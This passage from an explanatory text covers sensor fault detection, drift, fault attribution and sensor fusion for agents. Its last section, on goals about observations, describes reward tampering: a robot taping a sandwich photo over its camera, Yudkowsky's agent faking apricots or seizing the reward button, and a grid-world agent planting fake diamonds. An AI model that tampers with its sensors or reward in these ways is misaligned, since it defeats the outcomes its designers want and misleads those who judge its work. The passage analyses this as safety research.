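In this formula, γ is the average number of readings before a false alarm, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount each reading adds to the sum after the fault. For the thermometer, D is 0.53 bits, so raising γ from a thousand readings to a million adds only about 19 readings to the delay.

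Faint faults take much longer to detect. If a fault shifts a Gaussian residual by one standard deviation, D is 0.5 in natural-logarithm units, and with γ at 10,000 the delay is about 18 readings. Halving the shift divides D by four and raises the delay to about 74 readings. The agent must also choose P₁ in advance, and a CUSUM designed for one fault may respond slowly to another, or not at all.

Practical systems often use cruder rules to reduce false alarms. *Progress-Based Fault Detection* changes a robot's label from healthy to suspect only after a set number of suspicious samples in a row, and from suspect to faulty after a larger number. This prevents a single bad reading from triggering an alarm, but it delays detection and can miss faults that come and go.

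### Abrupt changes and learned world-models

A robot's designer can rarely write out P₀ for every sensor, but the robot may have learned a world-model during training. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) work with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a world-model and trains a robot's policy (its rule for choosing actions) largely on experience that the model generates. Engineers usually discard the model after training. Domberg and Schildbach keep it running, use it at every time step to predict the next 16, and later compare the predictions with what happened. They measure error as the average absolute difference between predicted and actual observations, and use a similar measure for rewards.

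In one simulation, the experimenters increased gravity by 50% after a two-legged walker had learned to walk. The walker dropped to its knees and kept falling as it tried to get up, and the prediction error increased with each fall. In another, they tripled the gear ratio of a robot arm's elbow, and the smoothed observation error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0. They also hit a real quadcopter with a broomstick. The error peaked at the blow and returned to its earlier level once the quadcopter had regained its balance. These changes affected the robot or its surroundings rather than its sensors, but the method would register an abrupt sensor fault in the same way. Domberg and Schildbach point out that the method can only detect an abnormal situation, and that interpreting one takes further knowledge.

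Some changes did not show in the average error, although they often showed in individual variables. Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, had the same problem with a physical model car. Their system retrains the policy and the world-model whenever an error is more than three standard deviations from its recent mean. When they put socks on the car's rear wheels, the car began to spin out of corners and its reward fell by about 20%. The prediction error for its rate of turning peaked, but the average over all variables hardly changed.

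Averaging error signals can hide a large change in one of them. Suppose a robot has 20 independent error signals, each with a standard deviation of 1, and one of them jumps by 5. The average rises by 0.25, which is only about 1.1 of its own standard deviations. A three-standard-deviation rule would therefore miss the change in the average but detect it in the individual signal. The car's system could still respond because it also monitored reward.

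In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in a simulated lunar lander. They fitted the detectors on 30 clean runs and tested them on 20 runs per fault, with the fault starting at step 166 of 500. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector gives a higher anomaly score to a step after the fault starts than to a step at the same stage of a clean run. A detector that guesses at random would get 0.5.

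| Fault | Best AUROC | That detector's average delay (steps) | Fastest detector's average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in readings | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Readings dropping to zero | 0.998 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Late readings | 0.697 | 322.8 | 72.6 |
| Gradual change in dynamics | 0.869 | 326.1 | 81.3 |

Several detectors caught abrupt sensor faults almost immediately. Late readings were much harder to detect, because each was a genuine reading from a few steps earlier and looked normal by itself. For the gradual change, the best detector by AUROC was an ensemble of learned dynamics models. It usually scored faulty steps higher than clean ones, but took an average of 326 steps, out of a possible 334, to raise the alarm. Mittag and colleagues set its alarm threshold at the highest score on clean validation data, which limited false alarms but made detection very slow.

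The benchmark probably makes sensor faults look somewhat simpler than they would be in use. Mittag and colleagues altered the readings after recording the runs, so the lander never acted on bad data. They created the gradual fault by changing how the lander moved during the runs, so it is also an imperfect guide to a drifting sensor.

CUSUM had an average AUROC of 0.495, no better than guessing. It was not the best method even on gradual change, where the experimenters had expected it to do well. The optimality result assumes independent readings and known distributions, so these findings don't contradict it. A learned model's errors often vary during a normal run, and that variation can raise the cumulative sum when there is no fault. Even on clean runs, CUSUM's scores tended to be higher after the point where a fault would have begun.

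### Why slow drift escapes

A slowly drifting sensor is difficult to detect because the agent keeps correcting its estimate towards the readings. Suppose the room stays at 20 °C and the filter has a constant gain of 0.5, so each reading moves its estimate half of the way towards that reading. The thermometer starts to drift upwards by 0.05 °C a step. If eₙ is the residual at step n, leaving out the noise, then

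eₙ₊₁ = (1 − 0.5) × eₙ + 0.05

At each reading, the filter removes half of the old residual and the drift adds 0.05 °C. The two balance when the residual is 0.05 / 0.5, or 0.1 °C, and it stays there while the drift continues. With a reading every 15 minutes, the thermometer is off by 10 °C after 200 readings, or just over two days. The estimate is off by nearly 10 °C as well, but the residual is still 0.1 °C. If the thermometer had suddenly jumped by 10 °C, the first residual would have been 10 °C.

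With sensor noise of 0.5 °C and a gain of 0.5, the residual's standard deviation is about 0.7 °C, so the drift raises the average of d only from 1 to 1.02. Detecting that increase at three standard deviations would take some 45,000 readings, or more than a year. A CUSUM for small upward shifts would detect the drift sooner because it uses the sign of each residual, which squaring discards. If it were set to average 10,000 readings between false alarms, it would need roughly 900 readings to detect the drift, and the thermometer would by then be off by about 46 °C.

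A lower gain makes the drift easier to detect. At a gain of 0.05, the residual grows to 1 °C before it levels off. But the filter also corrects errors in its estimate more slowly, and at a gain of zero it relies on dead reckoning alone.

An alarm threshold that adapts to recent data can absorb drift in the same way. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a monitor that raises its threshold q after every alarm and lowers it slightly after every quiet step, so that alarms settle at a chosen rate α:

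q ← q + η × (e − α)

Here e is 1 if the monitor has just raised an alarm and 0 otherwise, and η sets how fast the threshold adapts. If the anomaly score jumps by δ and stays there, the monitor produces about δ/η extra alarms and then returns to its normal rate of α, even if the fault continues. If the score rises by c at every step, the alarm rate settles at α + c/η, provided that c is less than η(1 − α). With α at 0.1, η at 0.05 and a rise of 0.001 per step, the monitor alarms on 12% of steps instead of 10%, no matter how far the score has climbed. These results follow from summing the update rule over time, and Atarmla's simulations match them closely.

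The speed of the drift therefore matters much more than its final size. In one set of simulations, a second detector monitored the alarm rate for increases. When the drift was fast enough to raise the rate by 3.5 percentage points, the detector caught every fault, even those that stopped growing at 4 times the standard deviation of the noise. When slower drift raised the rate by only 1.6 points, the detector caught 12% of the faults that grew to 16 times the standard deviation.

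A better detector can move that limit. Atarmla shows that the alarm rate of a self-adjusting monitor fluctuates less than it would if alarms were independent, because each alarm makes the next one less likely. A detector that accounted for this caught every drift at 1.6 points, while one that assumed independence caught 12%. Neither gave a false alarm in the test runs.

Having to tolerate harmless drift imposes a second limit on every detector. Suppose an agent must rarely raise an alarm over any harmless drift of up to 0.05 °C a step in either direction. Its thermometer is drifting harmlessly downwards at 0.05 °C a step when a fault starts to push the readings upwards at 0.10 °C a step. The readings now rise by 0.05 °C a step, exactly as they would under a harmless upward drift, so any rule that rarely raises an alarm in the harmless case rarely raises one here too. Atarmla proves that,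 for any fault that changes at up to twice the tolerated speed, some harmless drift would hide it in this way. This is a worst-case result, so an agent with good reason to think that such a downward drift is unlikely may still detect the fault.

### Gradual drift in simulated robots

Hong tested slow drift on learned world-models in a March 2026 preprint, which Atarmla discusses. The experiments used four simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and world-models of three sizes. Hong added a growing offset to each robot's observations and monitored the model's prediction error with three families of detector. The first measured how many standard deviations the error was from its recent average, the second tracked the error's variance, and the third compared the error with a percentile of normal errors. Each condition had 80 episodes.

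The detectors responded quickly to drift above a certain intensity but treated weaker drift as normal variation. This sharp threshold appeared with every detector family and model size, but its position varied. Within one robot's environment, the detector's settings predicted the position well (R², the share of the variation explained, was between 0.89 and 0.97). Across environments, they predicted it much less well (R² was 0.45), and a model's normal prediction error did not show which robots would have the lowest thresholds. An engineer would therefore have to measure how each robot's prediction error responds to drift.

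Classical change-point methods also did badly. CUSUM raised false alarms in over 95% of cases without drift, which Hong attributes to the world-model's error changing during normal operation.

Hopper, a one-legged robot, collapsed at nearly all drift intensities, usually before a detector had responded. At an intensity of 0.05, it fell within 25 steps and no detector fired. Hong concludes that no internal monitor could detect such failures in time. Hopper seems to have fallen before the detectors had enough evidence, so a faster detector might have worked, although it would probably have raised more false alarms. Atarmla interprets the failures as a case of the limit from tolerated drift, but that limit concerns faults that look like harmless drift for as long as the agent watches.

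Hong also tried a drift that rose and fell as a sine wave, and none of the detectors found it. Hong argues that this failure is fundamental, because the world-model absorbs the oscillation as noise and leaves no usable trace in the prediction error. Some of the detectors do no smoothing over time, which rules out the simpler explanation that the rises and falls cancelled out in an average.

The comparison between linear and sine-wave drift doesn't rule out size as the reason for their different results. At a nominal intensity of 0.01, the linear drift adds 0.01 to the offset at every step and reaches 7 after 700 steps, while the sine wave never exceeds 0.01. The average squared offset is over 300,000 times larger in the linear case. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the linear drift at this intensity raised the power of the prediction-error signal to about 200 times normal, while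 the sine wave left it at about 0.8 times normal. An offset as small as the sine wave's could disappear into the noise whatever its shape. A fair comparison would match the two drifts in size, for example by giving the sine wave a peak of 7 or stopping the linear drift at 0.01.

Theory also gives reason to doubt that periodic drift is undetectable in general. If a sine wave reaches the residuals with a peak equal to the noise's standard deviation, and the agent knows the wave's timing, the CUSUM formula gives a detection delay of about 37 readings at one false alarm in 10,000. With a peak a tenth as large, the delay is about 3,700 readings. Under Atarmla's limit, a sine wave can be undetectable, but only if the agent must tolerate other drifts at least half as fast as the wave at its steepest. The same condition applies to drift of any shape. Hong's results are good evidence that these detectors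 miss small periodic drifts, but they do not show what would happen with larger drifts or with a detector designed to look for a cycle.

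## Telling a broken sensor from a changed world

An alarm from a detector means only that the agent's prediction was wrong. Suppose the heater has been off all night and the thermometer reads "warm". The program predicted "cold" because it assumed that the heater was off, the weather was ordinary, the walls lost heat at the usual rate and the thermometer was working. The reading makes it less likely that all these assumptions are true, but it doesn't show which one is false. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem. An experiment tests a theory together with all the experimenter's assumptions about the instruments.

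*Attribution* is the task of deciding whether a mismatch comes from the sensor, from a change in the world or from an error in the model. With a single sensor it can be impossible. Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, models a reading as the true value plus the instrument's bias plus random noise. A 3 °C rise in either the true value or the bias raises the readings by 3 °C and gives them exactly the same probabilities, so no test on the readings alone can tell the two cases apart better than chance. The agent needs other information, starting with how likely it thought each explanation was beforehand.

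### Three explanations for a "warm" reading

Bayes' rule gives the odds of a broken sensor against a changed world after an observation *o*:

P(broken | o) / P(changed | o) = [P(broken) / P(changed)] × [P(o | broken) / P(o | changed)]

The first factor on the right is the prior odds. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the observation is under one explanation than under the other.

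Suppose the program considers three hypotheses about the unheated room. There is a 1% chance that the thermometer is stuck on "warm", and a 5% chance that the weather is warm enough to guarantee a warm room. Otherwise, conditions are normal and the room has its usual 10% chance of being warm. A working thermometer is right 95% of the time. After the first thermometer reads "warm", the program checks a second one, which reads "cold". The second thermometer is known to be working, and its errors are independent of the first's.

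| | Stuck thermometer | Unusually warm weather | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reading | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| Probability of "warm" on the first thermometer | 1 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| After that reading | 5% | 25% | 70% |
| Probability of "cold" on the second thermometer | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| After both readings | 15% | 4% | 80% |

The "warm" reading hardly changes the odds between a stuck thermometer and warm weather, because both explanations predict it. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05, so warm weather stays about five times as probable as a stuck thermometer. The "cold" reading has a likelihood ratio of 0.86 / 0.05, or about 17, which makes a stuck thermometer the more probable explanation.

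"Normal" remains the most probable hypothesis throughout because it includes ordinary errors from a working thermometer. But such errors seldom repeat, so if the two thermometers disagree in the same way the next morning, the probability of "stuck" rises to 77%.

The result also depends on which hypotheses the agent considers. In the earlier calculation, where the only alternative to a stuck thermometer was a normal room, three "warm" mornings raised the probability of "stuck" from 1% to 79%. If the agent also considers a warm spell lasting all three days, the same readings raise the probability of "stuck" to only 18%, and the probability of a warm spell is 77%.

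### Evidence that separates the explanations

A second sensor doesn't have to duplicate the first. Klymenko considers a slow drift in the readings, which could equally well come from a biased instrument or a changing quantity, and adds a sensor that measures how fast the quantity is changing. Adding up the measured changes gives the agent an independent estimate of the quantity. If the instrument is drifting, the gap between its readings and this estimate grows in proportion to time, while the noise in the running total grows only with the square root of time. If the drift per reading is a twentieth of the instrument's noise, and the rate sensor's noise is the same size as that drift, the gap after 100 readings is about 4.5 times its own standard deviation.

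Klymenko tested the method on 2,942 simulated events of thirteen types in a water tank and a heated vessel. A set of classical detectors and a fixed attribution rule, using one sensor, correctly attributed only 2 of the 207 drifts they detected to the instrument. They attributed 176 to the physical process and one to corrupted data, and left 28 undetermined. With the rate sensor added, they correctly attributed 198 of 213 to the instrument. The simulated instrument faults never affected the rate sensor, so the experiment shows how much a fully independent sensor can help.

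Physical limits can also rule out a real change. If a quantity can change by at most *ρ* between readings, a jump larger than *mρ* over *m* readings must come from the instrument or the data path. For example, if a heater can warm a room by at most 1 °C in 15 minutes, the room can't have warmed by 8 °C between readings taken 15 minutes apart, but a rise of 0.5 °C could be real.

Laws that connect different quantities extend this idea to whole systems. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed, 2026) simulated four oil wells with 15 instruments and trained a classifier to identify whether a deviation came from a failing instrument, the weather or data manipulation. The flows from the four wells must add up to the flow in the pipe they feed, so an error in one flow meter breaks the balance. With physical relations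 of this kind, the classifier scored 0.82 on macro-F1, which averages accuracy over the possible causes and has a maximum of 1. Without any model of how the instruments' readings should relate, it scored 0.58.

Knowing the conditions under which sensors fail also helps. The simulated weather effects followed the outdoor temperature and the amount of dust in the air. When Aljumaily and colleagues removed the features that linked deviations to the weather, the score for recognising weather effects fell from 0.81 to 0.75 at their main site. In the heater example, suppose the thermometer sticks 10% of the time in damp weather, and the program has data showing that the night was damp. A single "warm" reading then raises the probability of "stuck" to 38% instead of 5%.

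### Tests that the agent performs itself

An agent that can act doesn't have to wait for informative readings, but some actions reveal much more than others. If the program turns the heater on, it should expect "warm" whether the thermometer is stuck or the weather is hot, so it learns almost nothing about which is true. Suppose it instead turns on an air conditioner that can make the room cold in any weather. A stuck thermometer would still read "warm", so a "cold" reading would rule out that fault. A working thermometer would read "warm" only 5% of the time, so a "warm" reading raises the probability of "stuck" from 5% to 53%, and a second test with the same result raises it to 96%.

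Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, turn this into a general method for robots that have no spare sensors. Comparing whole images under every possible fault would be expensive, so the robot first reduces them to a few "reliability tests", such as the number of recognisable features in the picture or the number of pixels that stay still when the camera moves. It then works in four steps:

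1. For each possible fault and each action *u*, the robot predicts the distribution of test results r, as P(r | do(u), do(δᵢ)). Here δᵢ is the *i*-th fault, and "do" means that the calculation imposes the fault or action instead of conditioning on having observed it. This is the counterfactual part: the robot works out what it would see if this fault were present.
2. It scores each action by its *effective information*. For a given fault, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the results expected under that fault and those expected from a healthy system, plus the divergences from the results expected under every other fault.
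3. It averages these scores, giving more weight to faults that it considers more probable, and subtracts a penalty for straying too far from its planned path. A search algorithm looks for the action with the best total.
4. It acts, runs the tests and updates the probability of each fault by Bayes' rule.

The air conditioner makes a better test than the heater because it gives a larger divergence between a stuck thermometer and warm weather. The divergence is log₂(1 / 0.05), or 4.3 bits, if the program cools the room, and log₂(1 / 0.95), or 0.07 bits, if it turns the heater on. Cooling the room also works against the program's goal, which corresponds to the penalty.

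Han and colleagues tested the framework in a simulation of a spacecraft navigating around an asteroid with a single camera. They simulated three faults: an unwanted rotation of the camera, a broken lens that produced random pixels, and a region where harsh lighting hid most of the surface. They compared four methods. One applied fixed thresholds to the test results, one updated the fault probabilities without changing the spacecraft's movements, one added random movements, and one chose movements for their effective information.

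Every method identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds, but only the method that chose its movements identified mild ones. Random movements did worse, so the advantage came from choosing informative actions, not just from moving more.

This is encouraging evidence for active tests, but the conditions were favourable. The spacecraft always had a model of the fault, and the framework assumes only one fault at a time. A lens that broke just as the spacecraft flew into shadow would violate that assumption. Han and colleagues also built the predicted distributions from 30 simulated scenarios per fault, whereas engineers with a real spacecraft would have to get them from ground experiments.

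### When sensors fail together

Redundant sensors protect only against failures they don't share. Suppose each of three thermometers has a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. If a tenth of each thermometer's failures come from a power supply that all three share, they fail together about one time in a thousand. Adding more thermometers to the same supply would hardly reduce that figure.

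Shared causes also make agreement between sensors less informative. In the three-hypothesis example, if the second thermometer had read "warm" too, the probability that the first was stuck would have fallen from 5% to 1%. Now suppose half of the 1% prior chance of sticking comes from a fault in a shared power supply, which freezes both displays on "warm". Two "warm" readings then lower the probability of "stuck" only to 4%. An agent that wrongly assumed the faults were independent would be much too confident in its thermometers.

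In the worst case, every sensor relies on one source. Drasar (2022), in *Perception of the Environment*, discusses software agents that defend computer networks. Such an agent inspects its own machine through system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. If an intruder has taken over those calls, every probe the agent runs will return the intruder's answers. Drasar concludes that only indirect information could then hint at the intruder. Traffic records from another machine might be one example. Drasar also recommends active tests against a known baseline, but a test that uses the same system calls has the same weakness.

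### Weighting sensors by their reliability

When two working sensors disagree because of ordinary noise, the agent has no fault to find, and it can combine their readings. The best weights are proportional to the inverse of each sensor's variance. For sensors A and B, the weight on A is

w_A = (1/σ_A²) / (1/σ_A² + 1/σ_B²)

and the combined estimate has variance σ_A²σ_B² / (σ_A² + σ_B²), which is smaller than either sensor's own. If A has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C and B has one of 1 °C, A gets a weight of 0.8, B gets 0.2, and the combined standard deviation is 0.45 °C. The Kalman filter uses the same rule to combine its prediction with a new reading. (How an agent can find out its sensors' variances is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

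People seem to weight their senses in a similar way. In *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*, Ernst and Banks (2002) studied how people judge an object's size using both sight and active touch (the *haptic* sense). According to a summary in *The effect of active hand movement on visually perceived depth direction*, they added noise to what participants saw, and as vision became less reliable, participants relied less on it and touch became dominant. Using the inverse-variance rule, an experimenter can measure how variable a person's judgements are with each sense alone, then calculate the weights and variability to expect when the person uses both.

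Ernst and Banks's experiment was small, with four observers named in its acknowledgements, but *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* cites two later studies that also fit the rule closely. Results from other tasks fit less well. In Kirsch and Kunde's *Multisensory integration in virtual interactions with distant objects* (2019), participants enclosed objects on a screen with cursors they moved by hand. The effects were in the direction the rule predicts, but their sizes differed systematically from the predictions.

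The rule assumes that each sensor is right on average and that the sensors' errors are independent. Suppose ten thermometers each have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. If the errors are independent, the average of the ten readings has a standard deviation of 0.16 °C. If the errors of each pair of thermometers have a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.37 °C, and adding more thermometers can't bring it below 0.35 °C.

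A broken sensor violates the other assumption. Suppose thermometer A is stuck on 12 °C and thermometer B correctly reads 4 °C. With the weights above, the combined estimate is 10.4 °C, which is badly wrong. The 8 °C gap is about seven times what the sensors' noise would normally produce, so the agent should suspect a fault before averaging the readings. Ernst (2006) points out that combining redundant senses can give a more reliable estimate than either alone, and that one sense can substitute for another when the other's information is poor or missing. When a sensor has failed, substitution is better than averaging.

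### Acting without a suspect sensor

An agent that suspects a sensor can ignore it and use the others, or fall back on its own predictions. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, built agents that do each of these. They worked mainly with DreamerV3, the algorithm that Domberg and Schildbach also used, and measured Bayesian surprise (the change in the model's beliefs).

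For agents with several sensors, Zollicoffer and colleagues calculate the surprise from each sensor alone and rank the sensors. They then switch sensors off one by one, starting with the most surprising, and keep whichever combination produces the least surprise. With seven sensors this takes about 14 calculations, whereas checking every combination would take over 120. Because a missing sensor also causes surprise, they switch off random sensors during training to get the model used to gaps. They prefer different kinds of sensor to duplicates because the same noise would affect all the duplicates.

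They tested the method on three navigation tasks in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, and on three driving tasks in the CARLA simulator: stopping at a stop sign, turning right and driving on a four-lane road. They corrupted some of the agent's sensors with faults such as random noise, glare and delayed images, without telling the agent which sensors were affected. The comparison agents were an ordinary DreamerV3 agent, one trained on noisy images, and one that was trained with missing sensors but could not choose which to switch off. As more sensors failed, the ordinary agent's driving scores often fell to near zero or below, while the new method generally kept the highest scores. Delayed images hurt every agent. At least one sensor was always healthy, so the experiments don't show what happens when all of them fail.

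An agent with only one sensor has to use its predictions instead. Zollicoffer and colleagues built an agent that compares each image with its world-model's reconstruction of it. If the error is more than five standard deviations above its normal average, the agent cleans up the image and checks again. If the cleaned image also fails, the agent rejects it and acts on the state that its world-model predicts. On the four-lane road, this agent scored higher than an ordinary agent, an agent that smoothed its images with a median filter, and an agent trained to ignore irrelevant detail. The proportion of corrupted images mattered more than how badly each one was corrupted.

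The same idea helped Cosmos, a model that generates video. With 75% of the input frames corrupted, rejecting bad frames raised an average quality score from 0.755 to 0.810.

Zollicoffer and colleagues also tried two other ways of deciding which images to reject. One was Bayesian surprise, and the other was a classifier trained on 200,000 images with and without random (Gaussian) noise. These are the average scores on the four-lane road with 75% of images corrupted:

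| | Gaussian noise | Colour fringing | Jitter | Glare | Blocked view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 572 | −188 | −466 | −578 | 484 |
| Surprise | 242 | 106 | 72 | 100 | 276 |

The classifier did better than surprise on the noise it was trained on and on blocked views, but it failed badly on the other faults. Surprise scored modestly on all five faults. The thermometer's specific "stuck" status and its catch-all status involve the same trade-off. Scores varied widely within each condition, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

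While an agent relies on predictions, its errors accumulate, as in dead reckoning. A car that misjudges its speed by half a metre per second will misjudge its position by 5 metres after ten seconds. Zollicoffer and colleagues reset the agent's internal state to match the next image it accepts, which corrects the error but doesn't limit how large it grows before then. Their results are task scores, which don't show how long an agent can safely drive on its predictions.

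### Dismissing true bad news

An agent that models sensor faults can mistake a real change in the world for a broken sensor. Suppose a program expects the heater to have warmed the room, but the heater has broken down and the thermometer correctly reads "cold" three mornings in a row. If the program started with a 3% chance that the thermometer was stuck on "cold" and a 1% chance that the heater was broken, those probabilities are now 73% and 21%. If it acts only on the most probable explanation, it will ignore the readings and the pipes may freeze.

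Bayes' rule has no term for what an agent wants, so applying it doesn't lead the agent to dismiss a reading for being unwelcome. The program's conclusion is reasonable given its prior probabilities, but it is wrong to ignore a 21% chance of a serious problem.

Aljumaily and colleagues measured a related error, in which an operator mistakes deliberate manipulation of the readings for the effects of wear or weather. In their simulation, the system detected every attack at the main site, with a median delay of 1.7 hours. But when the alarm went off, it attributed 58% of the attacks to a harmless cause, because early evidence of an attack looks much like a faulty instrument.

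Taking costs into account removed most of these errors. In the cost table that Aljumaily and colleagues use, sending a maintenance worker costs 1 if an instrument is faulty and 50 if there is an attack. Calling the security team costs 8 for a fault and 2 for an attack. If these are the only two possibilities, calling security has the lower expected cost whenever the probability of an attack is above 7/55, or about 13%. The system can therefore respond to an attack even when it assigns a higher probability to a fault.

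| How the system chose its response | Attacks missed or treated as harmless |
|---|---|
| Most probable cause | 58% |
| Lowest expected cost | 11% |
| Lowest expected cost, with the option of human review | 4% |
| The same, deciding six hours after the alarm | 1% |

Each improvement has a drawback. Without human review, choosing the action with the lowest expected cost sent the security team to 18% of the cases that were not attacks, up from 5%. With review available, the system referred 55% of all anomalies to a person, and the costs were calculated on the assumption that this person recognises 95% of attacks. Waiting six hours is worthwhile only if an attack does little damage in the meantime. The costs are invented. When an attacker knew the physical relations and kept the readings consistent with them, the system detected the attack in fewer than half of cases and almost never recognised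 the cause as an attack.

The method of switching off surprising sensors carries a similar risk. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road and only the front camera can see them. The camera's image changes the model's estimate more than any other sensor's reading, so the rule may switch the camera off. The driving experiments don't test this, because the surprising sensors in them were usually the corrupted ones. A smaller experiment in Crafter, a survival game, comes closer. The experimenters changed the game itself, for example by making some cows attack the player. The supplement to *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* reports that choosing among different views of the game improved the agent's scores, but presents this only as a sign of potential.

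The agent with one sensor has some protection against mistaking a real change for a sensor fault. It checks whether its model can reconstruct the image without reference to what came before, so it should accept a familiar sight at an unexpected moment, such as a car braking suddenly. An event unlike anything in the model's training is more likely to fail the check, even if it is real.

Rejecting such an image need not be dangerous if the agent also becomes more cautious. The supplement to the version published at CVPR 2026, a computer-vision conference, describes a test with a new kind of event, such as an accident blocking the road. Agents that made no special response failed every time. Agents that had to respond safely, such as by pulling over, still failed 63% of the time because the strange images disrupted the internal state they needed for steering. When they also rejected those images,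 the failure rate fell to 7.7%, or one in 13, so the number of runs may have been small.

An agent can also make its rejection rule less strict the longer it goes without accepting a reading. In the winter-weekend example, the program rejected a reading of 12 °C because d was 15.1, above the threshold of 10.8. Suppose the prediction and the reading stay the same, but each 15-minute step without an accepted reading adds 0.09 to the variance of the prediction. After 19 steps, or just under five hours, d falls below 10.8 and the program accepts the reading. If the room really is at 12 °C, the program wrongly rejects the readings for about five hours instead of all weekend. But the program will also accept a false reading if the thermometer is stuck, so it should consult another sensor or run a test during those five hours.

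## How a model of the sensors changes which plans an agent prefers

Most of the sensor faults in the earlier examples were accidents or were caused by outsiders. An agent can also cause a fault itself, for example by holding a candle under its own thermometer. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on what its goal is about and what it expects the candle to do.

### Goals about observations and goals about outcomes

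An *observation-based goal* concerns what the agent's sensors report, while an *outcome-based goal* concerns the state of the world. If U measures how well a result meets the goal, an agent with an observation-based goal gives a plan *a* the value

Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where the sum runs over observations. An agent with an outcome-based goal gives it the value

Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

where the sum runs over states of the world. A heater program that wants the room to be warm has an outcome-based goal. One that wants the thermometer to read "warm" has an observation-based goal.

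The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the difference in Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an article on a website of technical explanations. Suppose designers want an agent to put one apricot on a plate. The agent sees the room through a video camera, and a person presses a reward button whenever they see an apricot on the plate. If the only way to get the reward is to put a real apricot there, an agent that pursues the reward does what its designers want. Yudkowsky lists four ways in which the reward and the apricot could come apart:

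- The agent makes cheap fake apricots that fool the person.
- It gains control of the button.
- It changes how a press of the button registers in its input.
- It takes over the input channel itself.

An agent that can do none of these things behaves the same way with either goal, so its designers can't tell from its behaviour which one it has. Yudkowsky turns this into a toy problem for researchers. During training, limits on the agent's actions ensure that it gets the reward exactly when it produces an apricot. The designers then relax the limits, which gives the agent easier ways to get the reward. Yudkowsky expects an agent trained by standard methods to switch to these easier ways, although he notes that nobody had tested this setup. The challenge is to train an agent that instead uses its new abilities to produce apricots more effectively.

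### Three agents and a sandwich

Suppose a kitchen robot can either cook a sandwich, which works with probability 0.8, or tape a photograph of a sandwich over its camera. With nothing over the lens, the camera is right 95% of the time, whether or not there is a sandwich. With the photograph in place, it shows a sandwich 95% of the time, and no real sandwich appears. The robot has tried both plans often enough to know how frequently each is followed by a picture of a sandwich. (All these figures are invented.)

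The first robot, the *picture-seeker*, wants its camera to show a sandwich. If it cooks, the camera will show one with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. If it tapes, the probability is 0.95, so it tapes.

A *naive sandwich-seeker* wants a real sandwich, but it assumes that the camera is 95% accurate whatever the robot does. Let *p* be the probability that a plan produces a sandwich and *f* the frequency with which the camera then shows one. Under the robot's fixed observation model,

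f = 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p), so p = (f − 0.05) / 0.90

For cooking, *f* is 0.77, and the robot calculates that *p* is 0.8, which is correct. For taping, *f* is 0.95, and it calculates that *p* is 1. The robot can explain what it has seen only by concluding that taping a photograph over the camera makes a sandwich every time. It chooses taping because 1 is higher than 0.8.

An *informed sandwich-seeker* has the same goal, but its observation model depends on its actions. It knows that a taped camera usually shows a sandwich when there is none, so it values cooking at 0.8 and taping the camera at 0, and it chooses to cook.

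| | Value of cooking | Value of taping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture-seeker | 0.77 | 0.95 | Tape |
| Naive sandwich-seeker | 0.8 | 1 | Tape |
| Informed sandwich-seeker | 0.8 | 0 | Cook |

The picture-seeker and the naive sandwich-seeker make the same choice for different reasons. A better model of the camera would make the naive sandwich-seeker cook, but it would not change the picture-seeker's choice. The picture-seeker already predicts the effect of the tape correctly, which is why it uses the tape.

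A fixed observation model can work if the state includes the sensor's status. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) uses the standard form, in which the observation depends only on the state. Putting tape on the lens then changes the sensor's status, which changes the observation. This is more realistic than making the observation depend directly on the latest action, because the tape stays on the lens afterwards. The naive sandwich-seeker goes wrong because its state records only whether there is a sandwich.

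*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) writes the observation as O(S; Θ), where S contains the features of the world that matter to the task and Θ describes how those features relate to what the sensor shows. Some changes in Θ are harmless, such as those that occur when a robot turns its head. The agent tampers if it pushes Θ outside the range its designers intended. The definition uses only the features that matter to the task so that it can count placing a photograph in front of a camera as tampering. The photograph changes how those features relate to the image, even though the camera still shows whatever is in front of it and so has the same relation to the world as a whole.

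In the paper's grid-world example, an agent should bring diamonds to a goal area. Its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of that area, and it can see only four squares at a time. Visiting a special square adds a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to the lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling all four visible squares with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

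If an agent's reward depends on the same observations it uses to choose actions, the agent has some reason not to tamper with them, because it may need accurate information to act well. The incentive to tamper is stronger if the reward comes from a separate sensor, because the agent can corrupt that sensor and still see where it is going.

### Ring and Orseau's delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked which kinds of goal would lead a highly capable agent to deceive itself. Their agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and chooses the action with the highest expected value. No computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for studying what an agent would do with unlimited computing power.

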